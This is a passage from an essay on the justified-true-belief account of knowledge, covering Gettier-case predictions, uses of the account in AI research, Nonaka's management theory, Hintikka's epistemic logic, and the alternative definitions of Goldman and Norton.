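Suppose that 90% of burglars who know stay all night, that 10% of those with Gettiered beliefs do, and that *g* is 5%. The probability that a burglar with a justified true belief stays all night is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, which is 86%. Justified true belief therefore predicts his behaviour almost as well as knowledge does, even though burglars with Gettiered beliefs behave very differently from those who know. It would be a much worse predictor in a town full of misleading informants, where *g* would be higher.

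The advantage of knowledge is also only a tendency. A burglar who knows about the diamond might find a forged receipt for its sale last week and leave, while one with a Gettiered belief might never discover that it rests on a falsehood. When a belief has to last only a few seconds, as with the passenger and the clock, the difference hardly has time to appear.

Da Silva (2018) discusses another objection, that knowledge can explain why a person *should* act differently from someone with mere justified true belief only if she knows that she knows. Williamson denies that people who know something always know that they know it. The objection resembles Kaplan's, since a burglar who can't tell that he has knowledge can't use his having it to decide whether to stay. But the objection doesn't affect the prediction. The burglar who knows keeps searching because nothing he finds gives him a reason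 to stop, whether or not he has thought about his own knowledge.

### The account in other fields

Researchers outside epistemology sometimes adopt the JTB account as a working definition of knowledge. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2019), in *Learning Ex Nihilo*, use it as a standard for learning in artificial intelligence. On their view, a person or machine has learned something only if the result is a true belief with a justification that the learner can express and others can examine. They conclude that most of what computer scientists call machine learning isn't really learning. In one of their examples of real learning, a dinner guest works out from the bottle and the bubbles that he is drinking expensive champagne.

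Bringsjord and Govindarajulu answer Gettier by dividing knowledge into five levels of strength, from "more likely than not" to "certain". They say Smith does know that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, but only at the lowest level, because his evidence supports nothing stronger. But his evidence would have been just as strong if Jones had still owned the Ford. So either Smith would still have known only at the lowest level, like everyone with ordinary evidence about a friend's car, or something besides the strength of his evidence must explain the difference between the two cases. The levels measure how good a person's reasons are and leave out whether she was right by luck. The demand for an expressible justification also rules out knowledge for a cashier who detects forged banknotes by touch and can't say how.

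*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) includes the account among five definitions that researchers could use to test whether a language model knows something. They credit it to Robert Nozick, although he is better known for proposing sensitivity. In their version, the proposition must be true, the model must be much more confident of it than of the alternatives, and someone must be able to trace the answer to training data or to sound reasoning. When they asked a small model, Llama 3, to explain step by step whether platypuses are mammals, its correct explanation was enough to meet this definition. The model failed a stricter definition based on consistent true belief, because it also said that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do. In their survey, 57% of computer scientists and 47% of philosophers leaned towards accepting the justified true belief definition.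 They don't test whether a model's explanation is what led it to the answer, so a Gettier case could arise.

In management studies, the theorist Ikujiro Nonaka adopted the phrase "justified true belief" in a 1994 paper on how companies create knowledge. He emphasised personal belief and how people justify it much more than truth. In his theory, an organisation justifies a new idea partly by judging whether it is worth pursuing, which may depend on costs and the company's aims. A false belief could pass that test. Nonaka also wanted to include skills that people can't put into words, which the JTB account was never meant to cover. In one of his best-known examples, a software developer trained with a hotel baker to learn how to knead dough, so that her company could build a better bread machine.

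The standard form of epistemic logic doesn't use the account. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka founded the field with a 1962 book. In his system, a person knows P if P is true in every possible situation compatible with what she knows. Suppose Anna and Ben each draw one of three cards, red, green and blue, and the last card stays face down. Anna sees that hers is red. Two situations are then compatible with what she knows, one in which Ben has green and one in which he has blue. He doesn't have red in either, so she knows that he doesn't have red.

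This method is exact, and logicians can use it to work out what people know about one another's knowledge. But it has no justification condition and doesn't define knowledge in terms of belief. It also implies that people know everything that follows logically from what they know, which nobody does. And it can't be used to settle whether Smith knows that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, because whoever builds the model has to choose first which situations are compatible with what Smith knows. Olsson regards the purest kind of epistemic logic as a limiting case of explication, in which exactness and fruitfulness get nearly all the weight, at the expense of similarity to the everyday concept.

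Other researchers drop the justification condition on purpose. In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), Alvin Goldman defined knowledge as true belief in order to study how well social institutions inform people. If the question is how many voters have the right information about an election, it may not matter how they got it. Goldman thought this was an ordinary sense of "know", but was willing to treat it as a technical term if he was wrong.

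Norton keeps justification and drops truth instead. In *Epistemic Fallibilism*, he counts a result as scientific knowledge if the evidence supports it well, whether or not it is true. Scientists can apply this definition at the time because they can examine the evidence, whereas they can't compare their theories directly with the truth. By this definition, Newton's mechanics was part of scientific knowledge in 1850, although physicists now think it is only approximately true. On the JTB account, the physicists of 1850 had excellent reasons for believing it but did not know it.
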